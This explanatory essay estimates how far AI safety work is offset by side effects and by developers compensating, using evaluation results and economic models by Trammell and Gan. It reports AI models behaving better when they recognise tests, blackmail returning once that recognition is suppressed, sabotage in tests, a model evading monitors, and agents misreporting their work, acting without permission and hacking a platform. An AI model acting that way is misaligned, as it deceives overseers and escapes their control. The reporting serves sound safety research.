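Safety training appears to cause most of the whistleblowing in two of the models and none of it in Llama. The company running the model would probably count unrequested whistleblowing as a failure, while people harmed by the wrongdoing might welcome it. An estimator has to decide whether the whistleblowing is harmful before subtracting it from the training's estimated benefit.

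*SteeringSafety* (2025) reports similar variation. The researchers adjusted models' internal activity to correct refusal, bias or hallucination (inventing facts), and looked for changes in other behavior. Adjusting refusal had widespread side effects. Reducing hallucination usually had few, but in two small models one version of the correction made political views and hidden biases fluctuate wildly. Reducing one type of bias sometimes made another worse. The side effects depended on the combination of method, model and behavior, so an offset share measured in one model is a poor guide to the share in another.

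Developers now publish many such results side by side. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 flatters users and hallucinates much less than Sonnet 4.6, but gives slightly more discouraging or moralizing replies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model cooperates with misuse less than any other the company tested and is more accurate than Opus 4.8, but hallucinates slightly more. These comparisons show which failures became more common, but nobody can attribute the changes to a particular safety method because successive models differ in many other ways.

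UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that Anthropic's earlier models often refused to help with legitimate safety research, while two later models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, almost never did. The institute also tested whether models would carry on with an act of sabotage. Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, compared with 3–4% for two earlier models, and Opus 4.7 never did. A developer can evidently have few refusals without more sabotage, but an estimator who looked only at Mythos Preview might conclude that fewer refusals had led to more sabotage.

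Side effects can also appear where nobody is testing. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) argues that safety measures shift risk away from obviously harmful answers and toward things researchers rarely measure, such as behavior in other languages or in groups of interacting models. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that training a model to resist attacks can leave it less safe than before, which would be an offset share above 1. These claims don't establish how often such effects occur, but they are a reason to treat any offset share from a fixed set of tests as incomplete.

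### Better behavior or better recognition of tests

Safety training can also affect the tests. If a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test, some of the measured improvement won't carry over to ordinary use. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, examined this in September 2025 after training models against covert misbehavior. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in their experiments, models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned that they were being evaluated. Some of the gains after training may therefore come from models recognizing the tests. The same review cites 2025 evidence that models mention being tested more often as reinforcement learning continues, even when the training aims only at capabilities. An estimate should therefore not attribute all of the increase to safety training.

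Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports results from 100 honeypots, which are invented situations that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, the model could delete incriminating files during a maintenance period when the deletion would not be logged. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and Sonnet 4.5 in none, but Sonnet 4.5 also wrote in more than 80% of them that it seemed to be in a test.

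Anthropic's researchers then tried to suppress the recognition. They identified 14 patterns in the model's internal activity that seemed to represent ideas such as "fake or suspicious content" or being tested rather than having a conversation. They weakened one pattern at a time and reran the honeypots. Each time, the model mentioned tests less often. Its rate of misbehavior was 0–5% in most cases and 8–9% at its highest. As a control, they disturbed ten random patterns with similar force and saw no misbehavior, so disturbing the model was not enough by itself to make it misbehave.

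The table shows what these rates imply for someone who had estimated that the full drop from 11% to 0% would cut disaster risk by 2 percentage points. It assumes that risk falls in proportion to misbehavior.

| Misbehavior with recognition suppressed | Improvement that remains | Share of improvement lost | Estimated fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11 points | 0 | 2 points |
| 1% | 10 points | 0.09 | 1.8 points |
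| 5% | 6 points | 0.45 | 1.1 points |
| 9% | 2 points | 0.82 | 0.4 points |

The 9% in the bottom row may be too high. Anthropic tried many patterns and adjusted the force to get the largest effect it could without making the model incoherent, so 9% is the most extreme of many results. Weakening a pattern may also have impaired the model's reasoning, or suppressed some of its ethical concerns along with its suspicion. But the model may still have recognized some tests, in which case 9% is too low. With only 100 honeypots, chance alone could move each of these rates by several points.

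The comparison is also uneven, because Anthropic suppressed test recognition in Sonnet 4.5 but not in Sonnet 4. If suppressing it would have made Sonnet 4 misbehave more too, then more of the improvement is real than the table indicates. Anthropic did suppress test recognition in a version of Sonnet 4.5 from partway through training. Misbehavior increased more in that version than in the finished model, in some cases to above Sonnet 4's rate. So later training improved behavior in ways that did not depend on recognizing tests.

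Other tests gave smaller losses. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 never did, but in every scenario it mentioned that it was being tested. Suppressing its recognition of the test brought misbehavior back in one or a few of the 50 scenarios. Even three cases (6%) would mean a loss of no more than 0.15. In tests involving financial crime, suppression brought back no misbehavior.

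Alexa Pan argued on the Alignment Forum that the Sonnet 4.5 results were evidence that recognizing tests made the model look better behaved. Anthropic accepted that this explained part of the improvement, but stressed that Sonnet 4.5 still did at least as well as its predecessors when recognition was suppressed. The results fit both readings. They don't establish how much of the improvement came from recognizing tests, but they give little reason to think that all of it did.

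This loss differs from the offsets described so far because the model's recognition of a test doesn't add back any risk. It means that the gross effect was smaller than the test suggested. An estimator who based the gross effect on behavior in ordinary use has already accounted for this loss and shouldn't subtract it again. Safety training can still do harm, however, if it makes future tests less informative. Anthropic suspected that the increase in recognition came from harmlessness training that covered situations similar to its tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

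### What a model says and what it recognizes

How often a model mentions being tested is easy to count but a poor measure of how well it recognizes tests. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being evaluated in 16.6% of UK AISI's scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. But when the institute asked the models directly whether a situation was a test, Sonnet 4.5 did no better than its predecessors. Apparently it had become more willing to voice suspicion, not better at spotting tests. The suspicion may also be weak. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 was occasionally unsure whether it was in a safety evaluation but rarely certain that it was.

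A model that recognizes a test can also change its behavior without mentioning the test. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use a certain coding style more often in tests than in normal work, then replaced the parts of the models' reasoning that mentioned a test. The models still used the style more often in tests, by 7 percentage points in the main model and 65 in a smaller one. Anthropic likewise reports that Claude Mythos 5 doesn't always say so when it is aware of being evaluated.

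Research from 2026 on how awareness of being tested affects models' behavior seems contradictory. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes experiments by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who inserted statements about being tested into the reasoning of open-weight models and found little effect on behavior. It also describes work by Aranguri and Bloom, who found that such statements made Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, refuse more requests. Ram Bharadwaj reports that the company Goodfire and UK AISI reached a similar conclusion, that newer open-weight models appear safer than they are when they say they recognize a test, and that saying so contributes to the effect. These findings may be compatible, because a small effect from changing the words, as in the first experiments, doesn't rule out a larger one from the underlying recognition.

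Experiments on internal activity avoid this problem, and at least one has shown that the technique can work. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, so they knew what behavior the tests would miss. Adjusting the model's internal activity made it behave in a test as it did with real users. A more recent experiment, summarized in *AI Safety at the Frontier*, reduced a model's mentions of being tested from 71% to 3% in a blackmail scenario. Blackmail then rose from zero to 13 of 180 attempts (7%).

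The correction doesn't always go in the same direction. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that making models more aware of a test increased their compliance with harmful requests about hypothetical situations, perhaps because nothing real seemed to be at stake. A test built on such requests would make a test-aware model look more dangerous than it is. For requests involving real data, the effect varied by model.

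This correction can change which safety method a funder should prefer. Suppose one method cuts misbehavior in tests from 11% to 0%, while another cuts it only to 5%, but the second method's improvement doesn't depend on recognition. On the test results alone, the first method is better, with a reduction of 11 points compared with 6. If suppressing recognition brings misbehavior under the first method back to 5%, the two are equal. Most of the patterns that Anthropic weakened gave a figure of 5% or less, which would make the first method at least as good, but the most effective ones gave 8–9%, which would favor the second.

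## One developer that responds to safer technology

Experiments on an AI model can't show how its developer will respond once the model is safer. In *Notes on risk compensation* (2024), the economist Philip Trammell uses a small mathematical model to work out how far that response would offset the safety benefit. He considers a single developer with no competitors, and he doesn't claim to know whether the offset is large or small for AI.

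### How the developer chooses

The amount of safety work is *S*. Capability, *C*, covers both how able the developer's AI is and how widely people use it. The AI either causes an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, or turns out to be safe. The probability that it is safe, which Trammell calls survival, is

*P* = exp(−*C*/*S*)

where exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*, and *e* is about 2.718. Survival is certain when *C* is 0, which stands for the most capable AI that carries no risk. It becomes less likely as *C* rises, and the drop is slower when *S* is larger.

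The developer's payoff is 0 if there is a catastrophe and *C* + *k* if there isn't. The constant *k* measures how much better the developer considers life without risky AI than a catastrophe. It is positive if the developer prefers life without risky AI, zero if the developer is indifferent, and negative if the developer prefers the catastrophe. Trammell defines a unit of capability as whatever is worth one more unit of payoff to the developer. The formula therefore allows for diminishing returns to technical progress, but it assumes that the payoff has no upper limit.

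The developer chooses *C* to maximize its expected payoff:

exp(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*)

A small increase in *C* raises the second factor by a proportion 1/(*C* + *k*) for each unit and lowers the first by a proportion 1/*S*. The developer stops where the two are equal:

*C* = *S* − *k*

If *S* is less than *k*, the developer sets *C* to 0. Otherwise, putting this choice back into the first formula gives

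*P* = exp(*k*/*S* − 1)

When *k* is positive, this probability falls as safety work increases.

Outsiders do the safety work first, and the developer then responds. If the developer had to commit to a level of capability before the outsiders started, it couldn't compensate, and the safety work would simply raise the chance of survival. Trammell thinks people often picture events in that order. He also has the developer do no safety work of its own, to keep crowding out separate from risk compensation.

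### Doubling the safety work

Suppose *k* is 0.5 and outsiders double *S* from 2 to 4. At first the developer chooses a capability of 1.5, and the probability of survival is 47.2%. If capability stayed at 1.5, the extra safety work would raise survival to 68.7%, a gross effect of 21.5 percentage points. But the developer raises capability to 3.5, and survival falls to 41.7%. The net effect is −5.5 points, and the offset share is about 1.26.

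The table repeats the calculation for other values of *k*.

| *k* | Survival before | After, capability unchanged | After, capability adjusted | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 28.7% | 53.5% | 32.5% | 0.85 |
| 0 | 36.8% | 60.7% | 36.8% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 47.2% | 68.7% | 41.7% | 1.26 |
| 1 | 60.7% | 77.9% | 47.2% | 1.78 |

Doubling *S* halves the proportional loss of survival from each extra unit of capability. The developer therefore adds capability until the proportional gain has also halved, which happens when *C* + *k* has doubled. If *k* is 0, capability doubles, so *C*/*S* and survival don't change. If *k* is positive, capability more than doubles, so the ratio rises and survival falls. If *k* is negative, capability less than doubles, so some of the benefit remains, though only 15% of it in the table. A negative *k* would mean preferring death to life without advanced AI, which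 very few people do, so the offset in this basic model is at least complete for any plausible *k*.

The developer rationally accepts slightly more risk in return for much more capability, which raises its expected payoff from 0.94 to 1.67 when *k* is 0.5. Someone who valued capability as highly as the developer does would welcome the safety work. Trammell's conclusion that the work backfires is based on survival alone.

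Safety work can also create a risk where there was none. With *k* at 0.5 and *S* at 0.5, the developer finds risky AI too dangerous to pursue, and survival is certain. Raising *S* to 2 makes it worth pursuing, and the probability of survival drops to 47.2%. Trammell's analogy is that if airplanes were still as likely to crash as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would fly, and fewer planes would crash. The gross effect of such a project is zero because there was no risk to reduce. The offset share is therefore undefined, and an estimator has to report the net effect directly.

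The survival rates in these examples are much lower than most people would forecast for AI. More realistic rates make the model's predictions stranger. For a small increase in safety work, the offset share is *S*/*C*. Take a developer with *k* at 0.9 and *S* at 1, which chooses a capability of 0.1 and runs a risk of 9.5%. If *S* rises by 0.01, *C* also rises by 0.01, so safety work grows by 1% and capability by 10%. The offset share is about 10, which means the project loses ten times its own benefit. That is implausible for any real project, and the most likely cause is the assumption that the developer can always gain more by increasing capability.

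### When capability reaches a limit

Trammell calls that assumption unrealistic. Even a developer with no safety concerns would stop increasing capability at some point, because greater capability costs money and customers can use only so much of it. Suppose capability can't exceed 2 in the example where *k* is 0.5. When *S* is 4, the developer would choose 3.5 but is limited to 2, so the probability of survival is 60.7%. The safety work now has a net effect of 13.4 percentage points and an offset share of about 0.38.

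Safety work can reduce survival at first even when its total effect is positive. As *S* rises from 2 to 2.5, capability rises from 1.5 to its limit, and survival falls from 47.2% to 44.9%. After that, capability can't rise further, so more safety work only increases survival, which passes its original level when *S* reaches about 2.67 and reaches 60.7% when *S* is 4. If one project raised *S* to 2.5 and another then raised it to 4, an estimator who judged them separately would find that the first did harm and the second did a lot of good, although the second project's benefit depended on capability reaching the limit, which the first had helped to bring about.

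Trammell expects this U shape to be typical. Early safety improvements made flying common enough for many people to die in crashes. Later ones made each flight much safer, because flying more recklessly would save passengers little more than a few minutes and a bit of the ticket price. The sharp corner at the limit is less plausible, as he points out, because making planes 1% safer probably does make pilots slightly more careless.

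The size of the offset depends on how much people are holding back for the sake of safety. Heroin is an extreme case. It kills fewer people than alcohol, largely because its dangers put people off, and Trammell thinks that if heroin were as safe as alcohol, more people would use it and more would die. He also mentions NASCAR, the American stock car racing series, where the evidence for compensation is especially strong. Racing drivers can gain much more from a little extra speed than ordinary drivers can, because they have rivals to beat.

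### Safety work as a price cut

Trammell explains the economics with the example of a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes. Suppose she has $10 and always spends half of it on each. If better farming halves the price of carrots, she buys twice as many carrots and the same number of potatoes. Economists call preferences like hers Cobb-Douglas, and her elasticity of substitution is 1. A shopper who cared only about calories would find the two vegetables easier to swap, and would buy more carrots and fewer potatoes. One who wanted a fixed ratio of the two for her stew would buy more of both.

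The developer chooses a combination of capability and probability of survival. Doubling *S* lets it have twice the capability at the same probability of survival, so safety work acts like a cut in the price of capability. Trammell compares safety work to the farming technology a government would fund if it wanted people to eat more carrots rather than more potatoes.

With *k* at 0, the developer's expected payoff is *P* × *C*. This is a Cobb-Douglas function, so the developer chooses the same level of survival even when safer technology reduces the survival lost per unit of capability. With a positive *k*, survival has value even without capability, which makes the two goods easier to substitute for each other. The elasticity of substitution is then 1 + *k*/(2*C*), or about 1.17 at the start of the example, and the developer responds to safer technology by giving up some survival for more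 capability. A negative *k* puts the elasticity below 1.

This result doesn't depend on the exact formula for survival. In a reply to a commenter, Trammell tries *P* = 1 − *C*²/*S* with *k* at 0 and finds that the probability of survival stays at two-thirds for any *S*. But he overstates the point when he says that all his results also hold for *P* = *S*/(*C* + *S*). With that function, once *S* exceeds *k*, the expected payoff always rises with *C*, so the developer has no best choice of *C* unless something else limits capability.

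Using the elasticity requires knowing how a real developer trades capability against survival. Trammell knew of no attempt to measure risk compensation for existential risks, and in the meantime he recommends guesses informed by theory.

### Misjudged risk and slow responses

Developers may be wrong about how safe their systems are. The table shows the results for four beliefs about the amount of safety work, again with *k* at 0.5 and a true increase from 2 to 4.

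| What the developer believes *S* to be | Survival before | Survival after | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its true value | 47.2% | 41.7% | 1.26 |
| Twice its true value | 17.4% | 15.3% | 1.08 |
| The square of its true value | 17.4% | 2.1% | 1.63 |
| The square root of its true value | 63.3% | 68.7% | 0.67 |

A developer that always believes *S* is twice as large as it is takes far more risk, but the offset share changes little because the developer exaggerates the old and new safety work in the same proportion. The third developer thinks *S* has risen from 4 to 16, so it overestimates the improvement and overreacts. The last developer thinks *S* has risen only from about 1.4 to 2, so it underreacts, and a third of the benefit remains.

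When test recognition inflates a measured improvement, a developer that trusts the measurement will also compensate for an improvement it didn't get. One commenter recommended telling people how little a project has achieved whenever they think it has achieved more.

When a developer responds slowly, safety work reduces risk by its full gross effect until the developer has built or released something more capable. This delay is one of Trammell's reasons for thinking that real offsets are usually partial, and it agrees with his observation that efforts to make things safer usually seem to work when someone measures them. But a slow response is also easy to miss, because a researcher who sees no change in a developer's plans a month after publishing a safety paper has learned little about the plans it will make in two years. Similarly, drivers may take years to notice that their cars have become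 safer, so Trammell doesn't accept the many studies that found little or no compensation as proof that drivers don't compensate.

### Which safety work to prefer

Based on the model, Trammell would favor, all else equal, areas where developers will be slow to compensate and work that is more effective than developers believe. In the extreme case, someone would make systems safer in secret, but developers usually have to know about a safety method to use it.

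He would also favor work that makes moderately capable systems safer without doing the same for the most capable ones. Suppose *k* is still 0.5 and the developer can release either a medium model with capability 1.5 or a large one with capability 3.5. A general project makes both models safer, while a targeted project makes only the medium one safer.

| Project | Survival with medium model (expected payoff) | Survival with large model (expected payoff) | The developer releases |
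|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% (0.94) | 17.4% (0.70) | Medium |
| General | 68.7% (1.37) | 41.7% (1.67) | Large |
| Targeted | 68.7% (1.37) | 17.4% (0.70) | Medium |

If the developer had to release the medium model in every case, the two projects would be equally good. Because it can choose, the general project lowers survival by 5.5 points and the targeted one raises it by 21.5. Even a much weaker targeted project that raised survival with the medium model only to 55% would be better than the general one. However, Trammell notes that other people may already be working on models close to release, so extra work on them is more likely to crowd out work by the developer.

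A developer with a lower *k* compensates less for general safety work. As an example, Trammell tentatively suggests that life without AI may be better in the United States than in China, because Americans are richer. If so, and if the two countries build very different kinds of AI, general work on the American kind would lose more of its benefit. For work that makes survival easier to achieve, but not capability, he would look for a higher *k*, since a developer that easily substitutes one for the other will then shift toward survival.

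Other ways of reducing risk avoid at least this version of the problem. A law could require more safety work and also limit capability, as the limit of 2 did in the example. Testing could show a developer that its system is more dangerous than it had thought, which would make it more cautious.

### Are developers holding back?

The main objection in the comments was that a developer can compensate only if safety concerns are holding it back. One commenter saw little sign of this in 2024. If developers are already going as fast as they can and never slow down, making their systems safer can't speed them up, and safety work is good "in the straightforward way." But the commenter thought it realistic that everyone might one day hold back, and that earlier safety work would then make them less worried and less restrained.

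Even then, the commenter expected much of today's safety work to help. When developers disagree about the danger, the least worried one goes ahead while the others wait. Research that gives them a shared understanding of the risk makes such an outlier less likely. This benefit doesn't appear in a model with one developer, and it would be greatest in the situation where Trammell's offset is greatest.

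Trammell largely agreed. He added a note to his introduction saying he didn't know whether compensation mattered much for AI, and he accepted that there wasn't "a ton of restraint" at the time. But he thought this could well change. The systems of 2024 were neither very capable nor very dangerous. If developers could build a system with enormous benefits and a large risk, they would have much more reason to hold back, and there would be more restraint for safety work to undo.

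Another commenter doubted that developers and safety researchers want different things, because many safety researchers also expect huge benefits from safe AI. The two groups may disagree mainly about how large the risk is. Trammell thought their preferences do differ on average. He added that a proportional disagreement about the level of risk does not change the logic of compensation, as the second row of the table of beliefs illustrates.

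### OpenAI's restraint in 2026

By 2026, at least one leading developer was publicly slowing its work for safety reasons. In August, OpenAI said that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it was developing. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had also stopped training new models for two weeks, after some of its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An OpenAI spokesperson said that these precautions had delayed Astra by "a certain number of weeks."

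OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October, but OpenAI scrapped the release over concerns its own researchers raised (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). According to Zeff's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), GPT-6.1 Astra could finish harder tasks on its own than earlier models could, but it did worse than its predecessor on two measures of safety. It wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe.

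The objection that developers show no restraint is therefore much weaker than it was in 2024, and Trammell's prediction has so far held up. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra also fits the model's account of what safety work does. If someone had found a way to correct the two faults, OpenAI would probably have released a more capable system in October. But commercial motives may explain part of the decision, since customers don't want an assistant that misreports its own work. Zeff also calls the decision a rare case.

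OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* suggests a simpler kind of compensation than Trammell's. Under the framework, OpenAI doesn't release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a developer applied such a rule mechanically and always chose the greatest capability that kept survival at 47.2%, doubling *S* from 2 to 4 would double capability from 1.5 to 3 and leave survival unchanged. The offset share would be exactly 1 for any *k*. Safety work would reduce risk only once the developer had no more capable model to release.

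A 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum had already described compensation in these terms. It argued that developers are deterred from releasing a dangerous AI because a product that fails disastrously makes no money and because they don't want to die. Safety research weakens both deterrents. Developers bear only a small part of the harm from human extinction, so they will accept more risk than is best for everyone. Research that brings the danger just below their limit can therefore lead to a release that is still far too risky for the world.

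The author thought that how bad this is depends on how AI systems fail. If failures get gradually milder as safety improves, any safety research does some good once a system is in use. If a system instead seems safe until it suddenly isn't, modest research may fix the small faults that would have kept it off the market but leave the fatal one. In the author's worst case, alignment is very hard and developers don't realize it. The author still favored continuing safety research, on the grounds that stopping a research program is easier than starting one. A commenter thought that stopping is often harder than starting once people earn their living from the research.

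It is hard to tell whether a release under such a rule makes the world safer, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had released broadly and the first to reach its "Critical" level of hacking ability. It came with stronger safeguards, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks it received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as the previous model. But it was also better at controlling its written reasoning, and it sometimes succeeded in evading OpenAI's monitors when testers pushed it to. OpenAI released the stronger safeguards and the more capable model together, as it would with compensation, but nobody knows how capable a model it would have released without the safeguards.

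The length of the delays roughly limits one form of compensation. If safety concerns hold a developer back by four weeks, a perfect safety method can bring its next model forward by at most four weeks. At the invented rate of 0.01 points of risk per week from the RLHF example, that adds 0.04 points. The offset share would be 0.02 for a project with a gross effect of 2 points, but 0.8 for one with a gross effect of 0.05. The limit is higher when developers hold back for longer, as when OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra instead of postponing it by a few weeks.

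Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic, by contrast, considered its safety measures solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. A developer that felt no restraint on its pace could say this, but so could one that had already compensated by moving faster because it trusted its safety work. To tell which was true of Anthropic, an estimator would have to know how fast it would have moved with weaker measures.

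Both companies' leaders have since called for a slower pace, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that developers and governments act together so that "safety keeps pace with capabilities." In Trammell's model, letting capability grow in proportion to safety work would leave the ratio *C*/*S*, and therefore the risk, unchanged, but under a fixed limit on capability, any safety work done after developers had reached the limit would keep its full benefit.

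## Competing developers that speed up when safety improves

The developer in Trammell's model takes risks only because it wants more capability. A developer with rivals may also lose the market to a faster one, which gives it another reason to speed up when safety improves. Economists have built several models of such races, and one is detailed enough to calculate an offset share.

### How rivals compete a breakthrough away

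In August 2022, Robert Trager and four coauthors circulated a working paper on the tradeoff between safety and performance. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* introduces an interactive version of the paper's model with a puzzling scenario. In it, safety researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and explain it to every company and government, but a few years later the systems companies deploy are as risky as they were before the breakthrough.

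The explanation starts from a curve that gives the best performance a company can achieve at each level of safety. A company that accepts more risk can build a more capable system and earns more if it avoids a disaster. A safety breakthrough shifts the whole curve, so a company can be safer at the same performance or perform better at the same risk. Each company wants higher performance in order to beat its rivals. If they all move far enough along the new curve toward higher performance, the safety gain disappears.

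An invented example, simpler than Trager's model, shows how the safety gain can disappear completely. Two identical companies each choose a level of performance, *p*. A company's chance of winning the market is its share of their combined performance. If it wins, it avoids a disaster with probability exp(−*p*/*A*), where *A* measures how safe the technology is. Each company maximizes its chance of winning without a disaster, so both choose *p* = *A*/2. When *A* is 2, performance is 1 and the risk of disaster is 39.3%. A breakthrough that doubled *A* would cut the risk to 22.1% if performance stayed at 1. But both companies raise performance to 2, and the risk returns to 39.3%. The offset share is 1, and each company's chance of winning the market is unchanged.

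The outcome changes near what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, which works like the capability limit in Trammell's model. If performance in the example can't exceed 1.5, the breakthrough lowers the risk to 31.3%, which is an offset share of about 0.53. If performance can't exceed 1, the companies are already at the boundary, so the breakthrough keeps its full effect.

Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety improvements may be most useful when companies care little about safety, because such companies push performance to the boundary anyway. More careful companies stop short of it, so only a large improvement is sure to make them safer. In the model, safety work is assumed not to move the boundary, but a method like RLHF, which also made products better, might move it outward. Modeling Cooperation expects companies at the boundary to compensate somewhat in that case,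 though probably less than companies far from it.

A breakthrough can even raise total risk in this model, but only if the improvement works equally well at every level of performance and the model uses one particular formula for deciding who wins. Modeling Cooperation calls both assumptions restrictive and thinks the result is highly unlikely to apply in practice. An estimator who agrees can treat 1 as a rough upper limit on the offset share from this kind of competition, while leaving a small probability for higher values.

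In some cases in the model, safety work still reduces risk among careful companies. This can happen when a safety method doesn't carry over to the highest levels of performance, like the targeted project in Trammell's model, or when only the leading company receives the method. If the leader is already at the boundary, helping the company behind it can also reduce risk. A funder might therefore reduce risk more by choosing who receives a safety method than by publishing it for everyone.

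### Three labs in a race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) has the most detailed calculation. In its model, three AI labs race through a "takeoff period," which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab has its own computing power, which doubles every six months. The lab spends 5% of this on safety research, chooses a share for capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers. It can't change the shares during the race.

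If a lab spends 50% of its computing power on research, the takeoff takes 18 months. Halving that share lengthens the takeoff only to 22.1 months. One reason is that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so half the computing power gives about 71% of the speed. Another is that a slower lab has more computing power by the time it reaches each stage.

At any moment, the danger from a lab is

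hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × exp(−safety knowledge)

State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and step hazard comes from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge accumulates, so a month of safety research at the usual 5% share cuts all later hazard by 8.3%. A slower lab therefore reaches each stage better prepared but spends longer there. The cumulative hazard, *H*, is the total hazard over the whole takeoff, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*). At a research share of 50%, *H* is 1.39 and the probability is 75%.

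A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Otherwise each lab keeps a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a prize for commercial leadership worth 3*B*. Arriving early improves a lab's odds without guaranteeing the prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by about 2.5. Each lab chooses its research share to maximize

exp(−average *H* of the three labs) × exp(−*rT*) × (3*B* × chance of winning + *B*)

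where *T* is the month in which it finishes and *r* is a discount rate of 0.25% a month.

Gan summarizes the labs' incentives by asking when one would accept another month of delay. He calls the resulting fall in *H* the value of a month, *V*. A racing lab accepts the delay only if

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

*N* is the number of labs, *κ* measures how much an early finish improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The discount rate is multiplied by *N* because, with three labs, each counts only one-third of the hazard that its own speed adds, so the hazard has to fall three times as much before a lab accepts a delay. This term is 0.75%. The contest for the prize adds 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 7.5%, for a total of about 8.3%. A racing lab therefore refuses any delay that lowers *H* by less than about 0.083 a month.

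If the labs could agree on one speed, they would accept a month's delay to reduce the risk of catastrophe by only 0.0025, since one of them would win the prize at any speed. They would put 0.06% of their computing power into capability research, and the takeoff would last 69 months and carry a 5.8% risk of catastrophe.

### How the racing labs respond to safety work

Gan tries two kinds of safety improvement. In one, safety research becomes more productive, so every lab learns faster from the same effort. When it is 1.25 times as productive, risk would fall from 75.0% to 63.0% if research stayed at 50%. But with less risk remaining, a month of delay removes less of it, and the labs speed up until a month is again worth 0.083. Research ends up at 61% and risk at 66.1%. The gross effect is 12.0 percentage points and the net effect is 8.9, so the offset share is about 0.26.

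In the other case, every lab has to spend more of its computing power on safety. At a safety share of 25%, the labs raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and risk falls to 53.6%. Gan does not report the risk with research held at 50%, but his equations give 45.9%. The gross effect is then 29.1 percentage points and the net effect is 21.4, so the offset share is again about 0.26.

The table covers improvements in productivity and in safety share, all from a starting risk of 75.0%. In the middle column, the productivity figures are Gan's, and the safety share figures come from his equations.

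| Improvement | Risk if research stays at 50% | Risk after the labs respond (research share) | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research 1.25 times as productive | 63.0% | 66.1% (61%) | 0.26 |
| 1.5 times as productive | 51.1% | 59.1% (78%) | 0.34 |
| Twice as productive | 31.6% | 44.0% (95%) | 0.29 |
| Safety share raised from 5% to 10% | 65.1% | 67.5% (59%) | 0.25 |
| Safety share raised from 5% to 25% | 45.9% | 53.6% (75%) | 0.26 |

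In two of these cases, the labs spend all their computing power on safety and research, leaving none for customers. The split is 25% safety and 75% research in one case, and 5% safety and 95% research in the other. These labs would speed up further if they could, so the offset shares in those rows are lower than they would be without the limit. A real lab would probably stop sooner, because it needs revenue from customers.

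All these offset shares are well below 1, the lowest share for any plausible developer in Trammell's basic model. They are lower because Gan's racing labs already give up little speed for safety.

### When better safety research slows the race

The labs don't always speed up when safety improves. Gan also considers a world in which safety research is only three-quarters as productive as in his baseline. Waiting then gives so little protection that the labs race at the 95% limit, and the risk is 89.1%.

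Suppose a project raises productivity from this low level to the baseline. If the labs kept racing at 95%, risk would fall to 81.4%, a gross effect of 7.7 points. But a month of delay has become more valuable, so they slow down to 50% research and risk falls to 75.0%. The net effect is 14.1 points, almost twice the gross effect, and the offset share is about −0.8.

The value of a month depends on how much labs learn from a month of safety research and how much danger remains for that knowledge to reduce. When safety research achieves little, making it more productive gives labs a reason to wait, but once it works well, further improvement gives them less reason to wait. Gan's baseline is near the turning point for labs at 50% research, where raising productivity by 10% changes the value of a month by only 2%. An estimator who borrows the figure of 0.26 therefore assumes that safety research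 has already passed this point, which nobody has measured.

### Safety work under a common speed rule

Compensation persists even when a common rule sets one speed for all three labs and removes the contest between them. Gan's rule maximizes the labs' joint payoff, and the speed that does this changes when safety improves. If safety research becomes 1.25 times as productive, the rule raises the research share from 0.06% to 0.22%, and risk falls from 5.8% to 4.9%. If the research share stayed at 0.06%, risk would fall to 3.2% under Gan's equations. The offset share is therefore about 0.64, more than twice that of the racing labs.

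| Safety research 1.25 times as productive | Racing labs | Common rule |
|---|---|---|
| Risk before | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| Risk after, speed unchanged | 63.0% | 3.2% |
| Risk after, speed adjusted | 66.1% | 4.9% |
| Net effect | 8.9 points | 0.9 points |
| Offset share | 0.26 | 0.64 |

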